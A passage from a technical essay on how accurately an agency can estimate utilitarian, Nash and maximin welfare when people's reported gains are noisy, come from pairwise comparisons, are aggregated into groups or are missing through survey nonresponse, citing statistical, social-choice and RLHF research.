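$$\frac1n\left(\sigma^2+\frac{s^2}{m}\right)$$

For a fixed total number of answers, the utilitarian rule does best with one answer each from as many people as possible. Under policy A, a thousand people who answer once give a standard error of 0.0037, while a hundred people who answer ten times each give 0.0068. Repetition becomes worthwhile if recruiting people is expensive. If recruiting one person costs $k$ times as much as one more answer, the best number of answers per person is about

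$$m = \frac{s}{\sigma}\sqrt{k}$$

With $k=20$, that is about seven answers under A but only one or two if gains are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The Nash and maximin rules need repeated answers for another reason. With $m$ answers per person, the bias of the logarithm becomes $-s^2/(2mg^2)$, which falls as $m$ rises but not as the number of people rises. To reduce the error in a person's average answer to a quarter of their gain, the agency has to ask them $16s^2/g^2$ times, which is 16 times for a gain of 0.1, 1,600 times for 0.01 and 1.6 billion times for 0.00001. For the maximin rule, a million people under B would each have to answer about 95 times before the lowest of their averages rose to 0.50.

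These figures assume that a person's errors are independent, but people may remember their earlier answers or misunderstand the question the same way each time. Averaging removes only the part of the error that changes between answers. Some errors also push everybody in the same direction. Dattner and Reiser (2013), in *Estimation of distribution functions in measurement error models*, mention evidence that the presence of a medical student raises people's measured blood pressure. Taking more readings with the student in the room would not reveal this error.

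A test–retest study measures how stable answers are by asking the same people the same questions twice. If gains have not changed and the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability $R$, and half the variance of the differences equals $s^2$. The right interval is hard to choose because people may repeat remembered answers after a day, which makes the answers look too reliable, while their circumstances may have changed after a year, which makes the answers look less reliable than they are.

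Persistent errors can make the correlation very misleading. Suppose half of the error variance under policy A comes from misunderstandings that people repeat. The test–retest correlation would be 0.63, though only 26 per cent of the variance in reports comes from real differences in gains. The correlation also depends on who takes part. With independent errors of 0.1, the same questionnaire has a reliability of 0.89 in the evenly spread population, 0.26 under A and zero under B. So an agency should not take a reliability figure from a study of, say, life satisfaction or attitudes to risk and apply it to a new set of policies. The standard deviation of the errors is more likely to carry over, but the agency would still need to check it on its own questions.

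### Recovering the distribution behind the answers

Random errors in people's reports blur the distribution of gains. An agency that knows how large the errors are could try to reverse this with deconvolution, a statistical method that estimates the distribution of true gains without identifying any one person's error.

The usual method splits a distribution into waves of different lengths, which together form its characteristic function $\phi$. Long waves describe the broad shape of the distribution and short waves its sharp features, such as a small cluster of people near zero. Independent normal errors shrink each wave by a known factor:

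$$\phi_r(\omega) = \phi_g(\omega)\,e^{-s^2\omega^2/2}$$

where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. To recover the distribution of gains, the agency divides the waves in the reports by this factor. With errors of 0.1, that means multiplying a wave of length 0.4 by 3.4, a wave of length 0.2 by 139 and a wave of length 0.1 by about 370 million.

The multiplier also applies to sampling error in the reports, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so a wave is too faint to recover once its multiplier exceeds roughly $\sqrt n$. By this rule of thumb, the shortest recoverable wavelength is 0.24 with a thousand reports, 0.17 with a million and 0.12 with a trillion. The Nash and maximin rules depend most on people whose gains are within a few hundredths of zero, and none of these samples can recover detail that fine.

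Dattner and Reiser show that, for normal errors and a class of smooth distributions, the worst-case error in the estimated share of people below a given value shrinks only like a power of $1/\ln n$, and that no estimator can achieve a faster rate. For one of their smoothness levels the power is three quarters, so going from a thousand reports to a million reduces the worst-case error by a factor of about 1.7, compared with about 32 for exact answers. Dattner and Reiser apply their method to estimating how many people have high blood pressure from imperfect readings, a problem with the same form as testing a quantile floor.

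Averages are much easier to recover than shares. Hall and Lahiri show that the average of any whole-number power of the gains can still be estimated at the usual rate, with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. For fractional powers, this rate is generally achievable only if the characteristic function of the errors falls off slowly enough, which it does not for normal errors. The requirement gets stricter as the power gets smaller. This weakens the case for one repair to the Nash rule, the power mean with a power such as 0.1, which needed a manageable sample size when answers were exact.

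The minimum is harder still to estimate. Adding the expected size of the largest error to the lowest report gives the correct answer under B, but only because everybody there has the lowest gain. With a million reports, the lowest is about 0.06 and the correction is about 0.49, which gives 0.55. Under A, if the badly treated people gain 0.01, a sample of a million contains 10,000 of them and the lowest report is about −0.38. The same correction then gives 0.11 instead of 0.01, because the lowest of 10,000 errors is less extreme than the lowest of a million. *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements* (2018) analyses estimators of this type for the endpoint of a distribution. They converge to the truth if enough people are close to the endpoint, but the error shrinks only like a power of $1/\ln n$, which is close to the best possible rate for normal errors.

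Other kinds of error do less damage. *Nonparametric density estimation from observations with multiplicative measurement errors* (2017) shows that if errors multiply the true value by a factor uniform between 0 and 1, for example, the density of people at zero can be estimated almost as fast as with exact data. The agency would have to know that its errors take such a form. Hall and Lahiri point out that the agency cannot recover the distribution of gains from reports alone if it does not know the distribution of the errors. Asking people more than once can help it estimate the error distribution, provided that they do not repeat their mistakes.

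Most of this theory also assumes that gains are smoothly distributed, but the gains from policies A and B are not. *Estimation of Distribution Functions, Their Jumps and Interval Probabilities Under Measurement Error* (Mynbaev, Martins-Filho and Brown, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method can estimate the share of people with exactly a given gain, if the analyst specifies that gain in advance. When errors are normally distributed, the estimates still improve very slowly as the sample grows.

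Strong assumptions can make the problem easy again. If the agency knew that everybody under A gains either 0.60 or some much smaller amount, a single report would be enough to place almost anyone in the right group. Even then, distinguishing a gain of 0.00001 from one of 0.001 would take reports from about 40,000 of the 100,000 badly treated people, because the difference is only a hundredth of the standard deviation of the error in a single report.

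### What one comparison per person can show

People often find it easier to say which of two options they prefer than to put a number on either. Developers of language models collect such comparisons on a large scale, typically without recording who gave which answer. An agency could avoid many of the problems above by asking only for comparisons, but would lose most of the information about how much people gain.

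Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give an example in which one option gives everybody a utility of 2 and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The totals are equal, but for each pair of people with opposite preferences, the product of utilities is 4 under the first option and 3 under the second, so the Nash rule selects the first. The maximin rule also selects it, because nobody gets less than 2. If everyone reports only which option they prefer, half pick each. If the utilities of the two options are swapped, the reports still split evenly, but both rules now select the second option. No sample size can reveal which option either rule would select, because the two populations produce identical data.

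Comparisons can even fail to identify the utilitarian choice. Suppose A leaves 20 per cent of people with 0.01 and gives the rest 0.60. The utilitarian rule picks B, because B has the higher average once more than 8.5 per cent of people get 0.01 from A. Yet 80 per cent of people say they prefer A. Their answers would be the same if the other 20 per cent got 0.54 from A, but then the utilitarian rule would pick A. Halpern and colleagues state the general result that two populations can give the same answers and have different utilitarian winners, unless the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with its advantage. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes a similar point about training language models, that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward when people's preferences differ.

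An even split can also have other causes. Perhaps everybody is indifferent and picks at random. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish random answers from a lasting division, but that asking the same people the same question twice can. Code the two answers as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people in their average answer. Then

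$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is the chance that two random people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is the chance that one person gives different answers on two occasions. If two people disagree half the time but individuals change their answer only 10 per cent of the time, $\tau$ is 0.8, close to its maximum of 1. Their bounds imply that about 3,500 repeated pairs and 14,000 single answers are enough to estimate $\tau$ to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The method assumes that the two answers are independent once the person's type is fixed, so a remembered answer would again look like a firm preference. Allowing people to answer "neither" separately reveals how many have no strict preference.

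However, repeating the question does not reveal how strongly people feel. In the example from Halpern and colleagues, both populations are firmly divided and everyone would repeat their first answer. To learn more, the agency has to ask each person a second, different question.

### When two comparisons are enough

Consider a grid controller that can be more or less automated and can charge flat or variable prices. In one town, half the people want automation, half want human operators, and nobody cares about prices. In another, half want flat prices, half want variable ones, and nobody cares about automation. The agency asks two questions:

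1. Do you prefer automation with flat prices, or human operators with variable prices?
2. Do you prefer automation with variable prices, or human operators with flat prices?

Each question splits both towns evenly, but in the first town everybody gives the same answer about automation both times, while in the second everybody switches. An agency that keeps each person's two answers together can tell that full automation would divide the first town and leave the second indifferent. If it asks each question of different people, it can't tell the two towns apart.

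*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a general theorem. It describes each option by $d$ numerical features and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. One comparison per person is enough to identify the average weights, and therefore the option with the highest mean utility, but not the spread of utilities. Two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights, from which the agency could compute the outcome under any of the three rules.

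Their positive result for the utilitarian rule is consistent with the impossibility result of Halpern and colleagues, because the agency may ask about any trade-off between features and ask different people about different ones. In the earlier example, it could only ask about two fixed options. A person's answers, averaged over all possible questions, point in the direction of their weights.

The assumptions are demanding. People's utilities must be linear in the features, and the agency must be able to construct a pair of options for every possible trade-off. Each person's weights must also have the same overall length, which, like scaling everybody's utilities from 0 to 1, rules out one person having more at stake overall than another. To work with gains, the agency would also have to describe the disagreement point using the same features.

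Estimating average weights to within $\varepsilon$ can require a very large number of people, of order $d/\varepsilon^2$. Two questions per person can also be enough for a moderately egalitarian rule, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of utilities from their mean. The number of people needed then grows only slightly faster than $d$, but the guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error takes 16 times as many people.

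The Nash rule needs more detail about the distribution. Ge and colleagues approximate the logarithm by a polynomial, which they can evaluate from the moments of the distribution (the average weights, the average products of two weights, and so on). If all gains lie between $a$ and $b$, and $\kappa=\sqrt{b/a}$, using the first $k$ moments gives an error in $L$ of at most

$$\frac{\kappa-1}{k+1}\left(\frac{\kappa-1}{\kappa+1}\right)^k$$

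The next table applies this to gains of up to 0.60 and an error of at most 0.05, ignoring errors in the moments themselves.

| Lowest possible gain | Moments that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.00001 | 330 |

With ten features and ten questions per person, the main term in Ge and colleagues' bound on the number of people needed to estimate the tenth moment is almost 100 trillion, before allowing for accuracy and confidence. With only two questions per person, the bound grows much faster. These are upper bounds, so fewer people may be enough, but the theorem that two comparisons identify everything does not make the Nash rule practical for a real survey.

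A single question about strength can replace the second comparison. If people answer yes only when their preference exceeds a fixed threshold, one answer per person is enough to identify the whole distribution for almost any threshold. This requires everyone to mean the same thing by a "strong" preference, and Ge and colleagues do not give a sample size for it. Halpern and colleagues also mention response time as a possible sign of how strongly people feel.

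### How much one person would have to tell the agency

If utilities are not assumed to be linear, the number of questions needed can become unmanageable even for two people. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) consider people who judge a policy by $d$ objectives, and assume only that doing better on an objective never makes anyone worse off. They prove that finding the policy with the highest total utility for two such people can take a number of bits that grows exponentially with $d$, even if the method is allowed to fail a third of the time. A comparison provides at most one bit, or slightly more if people can declare a tie, so the number of comparisons can also grow exponentially.

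The assumption does not cover policies that do better on some objectives and worse on others. With 40 objectives, there are about 138 billion ways to do well on exactly half of them, and none of these is better than another on every objective. A person could approve of any collection of them. Accepting an approximate answer would not help in the worst case, because the proof uses utilities of 0 or 1, so any policy that is not the best achieves at most half of the highest total. These are extreme preferences, and people whose utilities change gradually may be much easier to learn about. But the result means an agency cannot make up for complicated preferences by sampling more people.

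Linear utilities reduce the burden on people to a manageable level. Zilberstein and colleagues show that learning one person's weights to within $\varepsilon$ requires a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. In their study of heart transplant policy, participants answered an average of about 40 comparisons each. The researchers also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, and none predicted preferences more accurately than the linear formula. This supports the linear assumption for that application, but an agency would need to test it again for other policies, especially among the people with the most to lose.

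## When groups stand in for individuals

Many of these difficulties come from having to know how individuals fare. An agency can avoid most of them by treating groups as the parties, because it then needs only each group's average gain, $\bar g_k$. Independent errors in people's answers largely cancel out in an average, but an error shared by most members of a group does not. Suppose again that people report their gains exactly and that the survey can reach everyone.

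The maximin rule, which was hopeless to estimate for individuals, becomes practical when groups stand in for them, while the Nash rule can become the hardest of the three.

### The lowest group average

Suppose there are $K$ groups and every estimated average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. The lowest estimate is then within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest true average. It is at most $\varepsilon$ too high, because the estimate for the group that is truly worst off is at most $\varepsilon$ above that group's average, and at most $\varepsilon$ too low, because no estimate is more than $\varepsilon$ below its own group's average.

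The agency therefore only has to estimate all $K$ averages accurately at once. Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of a large error in each group, and the chance of a large error in at least one group is no more than the sum of those chances. It is enough to interview $m$ people in each group, where

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With 100 groups, an accuracy of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence requires 1,659 people per group, or 165,900 in all. The number needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a thousand groups would need 2,120 people each. Cousins proves the same formula for a family of measures of harm that includes the highest average loss in any group, the counterpart of the lowest average gain.

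The utilitarian rule is still the easiest, because errors in different groups partly offset each other. It needs about 738 people in total, spread across the groups in proportion to their size.

### The geometric mean of two groups

The Nash rule over groups picks the policy with the highest geometric mean of the group averages. This policy is often easy to identify from a sample. In the running example, the 100,000 people who rely on medical equipment can be one party and everyone else the other, with equal weight for each. If the 100,000 gain 0.00001 under A, B is the right choice, and the estimates still favour B if every group average is off by up to 0.177. Sampling 70 people from each group is enough to rule out larger errors in A's favour with 95 per cent confidence. When individuals were the parties, the agency needed around 6,000 people and had to distinguish a gain of 0.00001 from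 one of 0.001. That distinction no longer matters, because B is the right choice in both cases.

However, no sample size of this kind works for every population. In an example from Cousins, everyone in group 1 gains 1, while a share $\theta$ of group 2 gains 1 and the rest gain nothing. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the two group averages is $\sqrt\theta$.

Suppose the agency interviews $m$ people in group 2 and none of them gains anything. This always happens if $\theta$ is zero, so the agency's estimate after such a sample must be at most $\varepsilon$. But if $\theta$ is slightly above $4\varepsilon^2$, the geometric mean is above $2\varepsilon$ and the same estimate is wrong. The agency can keep its guarantee only if such samples are rare when $\theta$ is that large. This requires $(1-4\varepsilon^2)^m \le \delta$, or

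$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{4\varepsilon^2}$$

For an accuracy of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, that is about 7,500 people. (Two inequality signs in the 2021 derivation appear to be reversed, but correcting them barely changes the number.)

An ordinary mean near zero is much easier to estimate. By the same argument, estimating group 2's mean gain requires only 149 people. These figures are minimums for any method. The obvious method uses the sample average, which is zero if nobody in the sample gains. To make that mistake rare enough, the agency needs about 300 people for the mean and about 30,000 for the geometric mean. The geometric mean requires a larger sample because a square root rises very steeply from zero. If group 2's average goes from 0 to 0.0001, the geometric mean goes from 0 to 0.01.

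An agency can at least find out how far errors in its group averages could move the score. Cousins (2022), in *Uncertainty and the Social Planner's Problem*, gives a method that works for any rule whose score never falls when a group does better. The agency calculates the score once with every average at the bottom of its margin of error and once with every average at the top. If the estimates are 0.60 and 0.40, each with a margin of 0.05, the geometric mean lies between 0.44 and 0.54. If the second estimate is 0.04 instead, the range is 0 to 0.24. The method can also show that a wide margin for one group doesn't widen the range of the score. If one group averages 0.4 with a margin of 0.1 and another 0.9 with a margin of 0.4, the lower average is between 0.3 and 0.5, the same range as if the agency knew the second average exactly.

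### Unequal weights

The Nash rule gets harder still if group 2 has a smaller weight, $w$. The geometric mean in the example is then $\theta^w$, and the same argument gives

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{-\ln\left(1-(2\varepsilon)^{1/w}\right)}$$

The table uses an accuracy of only 0.05, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Weight of group 2 | People needed from group 2, at least |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 299 |
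| 1/4 | 30,000 |
| 1/10 | 30 billion |
| 1/100 | $3\times10^{100}$ |

The required sample grows without limit as a group's weight shrinks. A group with a small weight hardly lowers the geometric mean until its own average is very close to zero, but at zero the whole score is zero. A sample cannot show whether the average is zero or just very small. With 100 equally weighted groups, each has a weight of 1/100, so the accuracy that took 1,659 people per group under the maximin rule is out of reach in the worst case.

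Although real groups are finite, estimating the geometric mean of their average gains can still require interviewing almost everyone in a group. Suppose there are ten equally weighted regions of a million people each, and everybody in nine of them gains 1. The geometric mean is 0 if nobody in the tenth region gains anything, but about 0.25 if just one person there gains 1. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding that person, the agency would have to interview 950,000 people in the region.

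A group average can be this close to zero only if nearly everybody in the group gets nearly nothing, which should be rare. Survey estimates can also help rule it out. If all the estimated averages are above 0.5 and the margins of error are 0.05, the estimated geometric mean is wrong by at most about 10 per cent, whatever the weights. When the parties are individuals, a survey cannot give such a bound, because anybody it missed might have a gain near zero.

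### Learning by trial

An AI system might try out policies and observe the results instead of relying on a survey. *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization* (Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo, 2024) studies this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options and sees only that option's result. The learner's regret is the total welfare it loses over $T$ rounds compared with using the best mix of options from the start.

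Let $N$ be the number of agents, each of which could be a group. Earlier algorithms achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$ when welfare is the product of the agents' expected utilities. When welfare is the geometric mean instead, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best achievable order is $T^{(N-1)/N}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The two rates are the same for two agents. With ten agents, halving the average regret per round takes about 1,000 times as many rounds under the geometric mean and four times as many under the product.

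Their proof uses a case much like Cousins's. Suppose there are ten agents, ten options and a million rounds. Nine agents always get a utility of 1. The tenth gets nothing from nine of the options and has a one in 100,000 chance of getting 1 from the other. A learner that tries all the options equally often uses the good one about 100,000 times, and 37 per cent of the time it never succeeds. Until it does, the learner has no way to distinguish the options and can do no better than mix them evenly. The geometric mean is then 0.25 instead of 0.32, a loss of about 0.065 per round. Measured by the product, the loss is 0.000009 per round, or nine over the million rounds.

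Regret of order $\sqrt T$ is possible for the geometric mean if the learner sees the results of every option after each round. But in that part of the paper, Zhang and colleagues also calculate welfare from each round's actual utilities instead of the expected ones. The tenth agent in the example gets nothing in almost every round whatever the learner does, so the regret is small. An agency that cares about group averages cannot rely on this result. Even if it asked about all ten policies in every interview, it might conduct a million interviews without seeing a gain that occurs, on average, once per million.

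### Pessimistic optimisation

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues use for the bandit problem optimistically favours options that may be better than they look, because trying them is informative. An agency with a fixed set of data cannot learn more by trying options, so it has reason to disfavour those that may be worse than they look.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse this approach for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system on people's comparisons between its outputs. They assume that the data record which party made each comparison, since pooled comparisons can hide the option that the Nash and maximin rules would choose. They prove guarantees for utilitarian, Nash and maximin welfare. The method has four steps:

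1. Estimate each party's rewards from its own comparisons. Zhong and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the parties' weights are built from a few shared patterns, so a party with little data can borrow strength from the others.
2. For each party, find all the rewards that are reasonably compatible with the data.
3. Score every policy by its welfare under the least favourable of those rewards.
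4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the next example, the data say little about how group 2 would fare under policy C.

| | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain, group 1 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Average gain, group 2 | 0.50 ± 0.30 | 0.48 ± 0.05 |
| Lowest average, estimated | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Lowest average, pessimistic | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean, estimated | 0.55 | 0.50 |
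| Geometric mean, pessimistic | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The ordinary estimates favour C under both rules, and the pessimistic ones favour D.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Let $W(x)$ be the true welfare of policy $x$ and $W_{\text{low}}(x)$ its pessimistic score. If the true rewards are among those that step 2 keeps, the score is never above the truth. The chosen policy $\hat x$ also scores at least as high as the best policy $x^*$. Therefore

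$$W(x^*)-W(\hat x)\;\le\;W(x^*)-W_{\text{low}}(x^*)$$

The loss is at most the uncertainty about the best policy, however little the agency knows about the others. Zhong and colleagues therefore need the data to cover good policies well. It also means the method favours policies that people have already studied. A new policy that would help a neglected group may lose because nobody has collected data on it. This bias protects the status quo, though it is probably acceptable for a safety specification.

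A guarantee for all three rules is compatible with the bandit result if Nash welfare is measured by the product, or if gains stay well above zero. With good coverage and a correct model, the error in each party's estimated gain typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The mean and the minimum change by no more than the largest of these errors, and the product by no more than their sum, so the errors in all three shrink at the same rate.

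The geometric mean does not, because if one of $K$ equally weighted parties gains almost nothing, an error of $\eta$ in its gain can change the mean by up to $\eta^{1/K}$. The worst-case error then shrinks only like $n^{-1/(2K)}$, so with ten parties, halving it takes about a million times as much data. This is slower than the best bandit rate because people who barely prefer one option to another choose almost at random, which keeps comparisons noisy when gains are near zero. Zhang and colleagues get the same exponent on $n$ for their own algorithm if its margins of error do not narrow for low utilities.

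The faster rate for the product is also less useful than it appears. If ten regions each average 0.594 under A and 0.55 under B, the products are about 0.0055 and 0.0025, so estimating the product to within 0.01 would not help to choose between them.

### Small groups and overfitting

A policy can look good for a small group because of who happened to be in the sample. Suppose an agency compares 100 policies that all give a small group an average gain of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across members. If it interviews ten members and the errors for different policies are independent, the best-looking policy will appear to give the group an average gain of about 0.66. If it interviews 1,000, that figure falls to about 0.52. This error, which statisticians call overfitting, does the most damage under rules that give the most weight to the worst-off group, because a chance overestimate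 for that group can determine which policy is chosen.

Cousins observed this in an experiment with the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, training a classifier to predict whether people in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year. Under ordinary training, the classifier was generally most accurate for white and Asian or Pacific Islander people. As Cousins gave more weight to the racial groups with the highest error, results for those groups generally improved, including on people who were not in the training data. But the gap between training and test results also grew, especially for small groups. Native Americans made up less than 1 per cent of the data, and for groups of around 400 people the standard theoretical guarantees were mostly too weak to be informative.

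Cousins later proposed a pessimistic remedy, in which the learner assumes that each group's loss is at the top of its margin of error, so groups with little data get more attention. For the agency, the effect depends on the rule. If a group's margin is equally wide under every policy, pessimism lowers every utilitarian score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. Under the maximin rule, the poorly studied group is more likely to decide the outcome.

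### Dividing the interviews among groups

Sampling in proportion to population is often a poor choice when the parties are groups. In the example where the 100,000 are one party, a proportional sample of 1,000 people includes only ten of them. At 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 0.47 for their average and 0.05 for everybody else's. If the agency instead interviews 500 people from each party, both margins are 0.07.

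An equal split is not always best either. Cousins applies the maximin rule to two hypothetical groups with average utilities of 1 and 10. Once the agency knows the second average to within 9, learning more about it is pointless, so all further interviews should go to the first group.

Cousins also works out the approximate value of one more interview. For a power mean of gains, with power $p$ no higher than 1, the corresponding formula says that another interview in group $k$ narrows the uncertainty about welfare by about

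$$\frac{w_k\,\varepsilon_k}{2m_k}\left(\frac{M_p}{\bar g_k}\right)^{1-p}$$

where $w_k$ is the group's weight, $\varepsilon_k$ its current margin of error and $m_k$ the number of its members interviewed so far. The last factor measures how badly off the group is compared with overall welfare. Suppose two groups average 0.6 and 0.1 and are alike in every other respect. An extra interview in the second is worth as much as one in the first under the utilitarian rule and six times as much under the Nash rule. Under the maximin rule, only the second group's interviews have any value.

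The agency does not know these averages in advance, so Cousins gives an algorithm that allocates interviews as the results come in. It starts with a small sample from every group. It then picks the group where more interviews should reduce the uncertainty most for their cost, enlarges that group's sample by a fixed proportion, and repeats until it can show that the chosen policy is close enough to the best. A misleading sample could make the algorithm stop too early at any check, so it divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among the checks. Enlarging samples proportionally, rather than adding one person at a time, keeps the number of checks small.

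### What a group average hides

Comparing group averages improves accuracy, but it makes the rule utilitarian within each group, however egalitarian it is between groups. In the running example, a group's average under A falls below 0.55 only if more than about 8.5 per cent of its members gain as little as 0.01. The table divides the ten million people into equal groups. It shows how many interviews the maximin rule needs for an accuracy of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence, ignoring the finite population correction, and how many members of each group could gain as little as 0.01 under A with A still ranking above B.

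| Groups | Members of each | Interviews in total | Badly treated members of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 738 | 850,000 |
| 10 | 1 million | 11,990 | 85,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 165,900 | 8,500 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.1 million | 850 |

Smaller groups give more protection to badly treated people who are concentrated in one group, but require more interviews. They don't protect those who are spread evenly across groups. In every row, A can treat about 850,000 people badly in total if each group contains its share of them.

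The agency could also define overlapping groups, such as by region, age and medical condition, so that one interview counts towards several groups. Because the sample needed per group grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, even 10,000 groups would need no more than 2,580 people each. The agency should include the groups that a policy is most likely to harm, such as people on a register of home medical equipment, but somebody has to think of those groups in advance.

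### Who draws the groups

Zhong and colleagues take the list of parties and their weights as given, but in practice whoever draws up the list can influence the result. Under the Nash rule with equal weights, splitting a party into several gives its members more influence. With the 100,000 as one party and everybody else as another, A wins only if the 100,000 gain more than 0.504. If everybody else counts as nine parties, the threshold falls to 0.25, and if they count as 99, to 0.0001.

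Weighting the groups by population removes this incentive because, as Cousins points out, splitting a group into parts with equal gains then has no effect. But weighting by population also gives small groups small weights, and the geometric mean is hardest to estimate when weights are small. An agency that uses the Nash rule over groups therefore has to choose between a rule that can be manipulated and one that may be impossible to estimate when a small group gets almost nothing.

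The maximin rule has a different weakness. A group's average lies between the averages of its parts, so splitting a group can lower the minimum but never raise it. Anyone who wants a policy to look acceptable therefore has a reason to merge groups.

Groups may be the right parties if they do the bargaining, as patients' associations or regional councils might. If they are only a way to make the statistics manageable, an agency could add a separate check on the people inside them. If it interviews 757 people in each of 100 groups and finds nobody below a stated floor, it can be 95 per cent confident that in every group fewer than 1 per cent of members are below that floor. Estimating the averages already requires more than twice as many interviews, so the same interviews could serve both purposes.

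## People whom the sample never reaches

The sample sizes so far assume that everyone the agency selects will answer, but in practice few people do. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center invited 5,854 members of its panel, and 5,119 of them, or 87 per cent, responded. But most of the people Pew had approached to join the panel never joined or had since left. The response rate including them was 3 per cent.

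Suppose again that individuals are the parties and that those who answer report their gains exactly. Let $\pi$ be the share of people who would not answer if asked. As the sample grows, the average answer approaches the mean gain of the people who would answer, so it ends up too high by

$$\pi\left(\bar g_{\text{answer}}-\bar g_{\text{silent}}\right)$$

The sample size does not appear in this formula, so interviewing more people narrows the margin of error but does not reduce the bias. If 30 per cent would not answer, and they gain 0.1 less on average than everybody else, the estimate is 0.03 too high whether the agency interviews a thousand people or a million.

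### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for this error. Let $z_i$ be 1 if person $i$'s answer reaches the agency and 0 if it does not, and let $f$ be the share of the population who answered. The average answer is the population mean of $z_ig_i$ divided by $f$. Subtracting the true mean leaves

$$\hat U-U=\frac{\text{Cov}(z,g)}{f}$$

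A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $z$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Therefore

$$\hat U-U=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between answering and gain. The formula is pure algebra and holds however the answers came in.

Suppose 100,000 of the ten million people answer, so that $f$ is 0.01, and the correlation is 0.005. The error is then $0.005\times\sqrt{99}\,\sigma$, or about $0.05\sigma$. A random sample has a typical error that large if it contains

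$$\frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}\approx 404$$

people, so the 100,000 answers are worth about 400 random ones. The usual 95 per cent margin of error would be only $0.006\sigma$, an eighth of the actual error.

A small difference in response rates can produce a correlation of 0.005 between how much people gain and whether they answer. If half the population gains 1 and the other half 0, it arises when 1.05 per cent of the first half answer and 0.95 per cent of the second. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey of the 2016 US election.

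In a random sample the correlation is typically about $1/\sqrt N$, or 0.0003 for ten million people. It shrinks as the population grows, which is why population size hardly mattered for the utilitarian rule. When people choose whether to respond, the correlation need not be that small. If the agency invites twice as many people and the same kinds of people respond, $f$ doubles, but the correlation rises just enough to leave the error unchanged.

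### The vaccination surveys of 2021

Survey researchers can rarely measure this error, because they seldom know the true answer. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared that count with three online surveys that asked adults whether they had received a first dose.

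| Survey | Typical number of answers | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 14 percentage points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a round | 4.2 percentage points |

In April, a week of Delphi-Facebook answers was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey's 95 per cent intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while those of the two large surveys almost never did. The CDC count was imperfect, but the pattern remained when Bradley and colleagues allowed for errors of up to 10 per cent in it.

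The surveys differed mainly in whom they could reach. Delphi-Facebook recruited active Facebook users. The Household Pulse contacted people by text message and email, which excluded about a fifth of the households on the Census Bureau's address list. Axios-Ipsos used a panel that Ipsos recruited by post, giving tablets and internet access to members who had none. In one round, leaving out the 21 respondents from this group raised the estimated vaccination rate by half a percentage point.

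A small survey can be inaccurate. Of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked, two missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compares 34 German surveys with official vaccination rates and reports a median error of 9.8 percentage points.

When an agency only wants to rank policies A and B and asks the same people about both, the bias cancels only if the difference between a person's gains under A and B is uncorrelated with answering, because Meng's identity applies to that difference too. The vaccination surveys give little reason to expect this. Both large surveys also overestimated how fast vaccination was rising. In March 2021, their rankings of the US states had rank correlations of only about 0.3 with the CDC's, though these rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 by May.

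### How wrong the estimate could be

Without a benchmark, an agency can still work out the range of values that its data allow. Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, do this by assigning the lowest possible value to everybody who did not answer, and then the highest. Suppose gains lie between 0 and 1, 30 per cent of people do not answer, and everybody who answers gains 0.60. The mean gain is then at least $0.7\times0.60=0.42$ and at most $0.42+0.3=0.72$.

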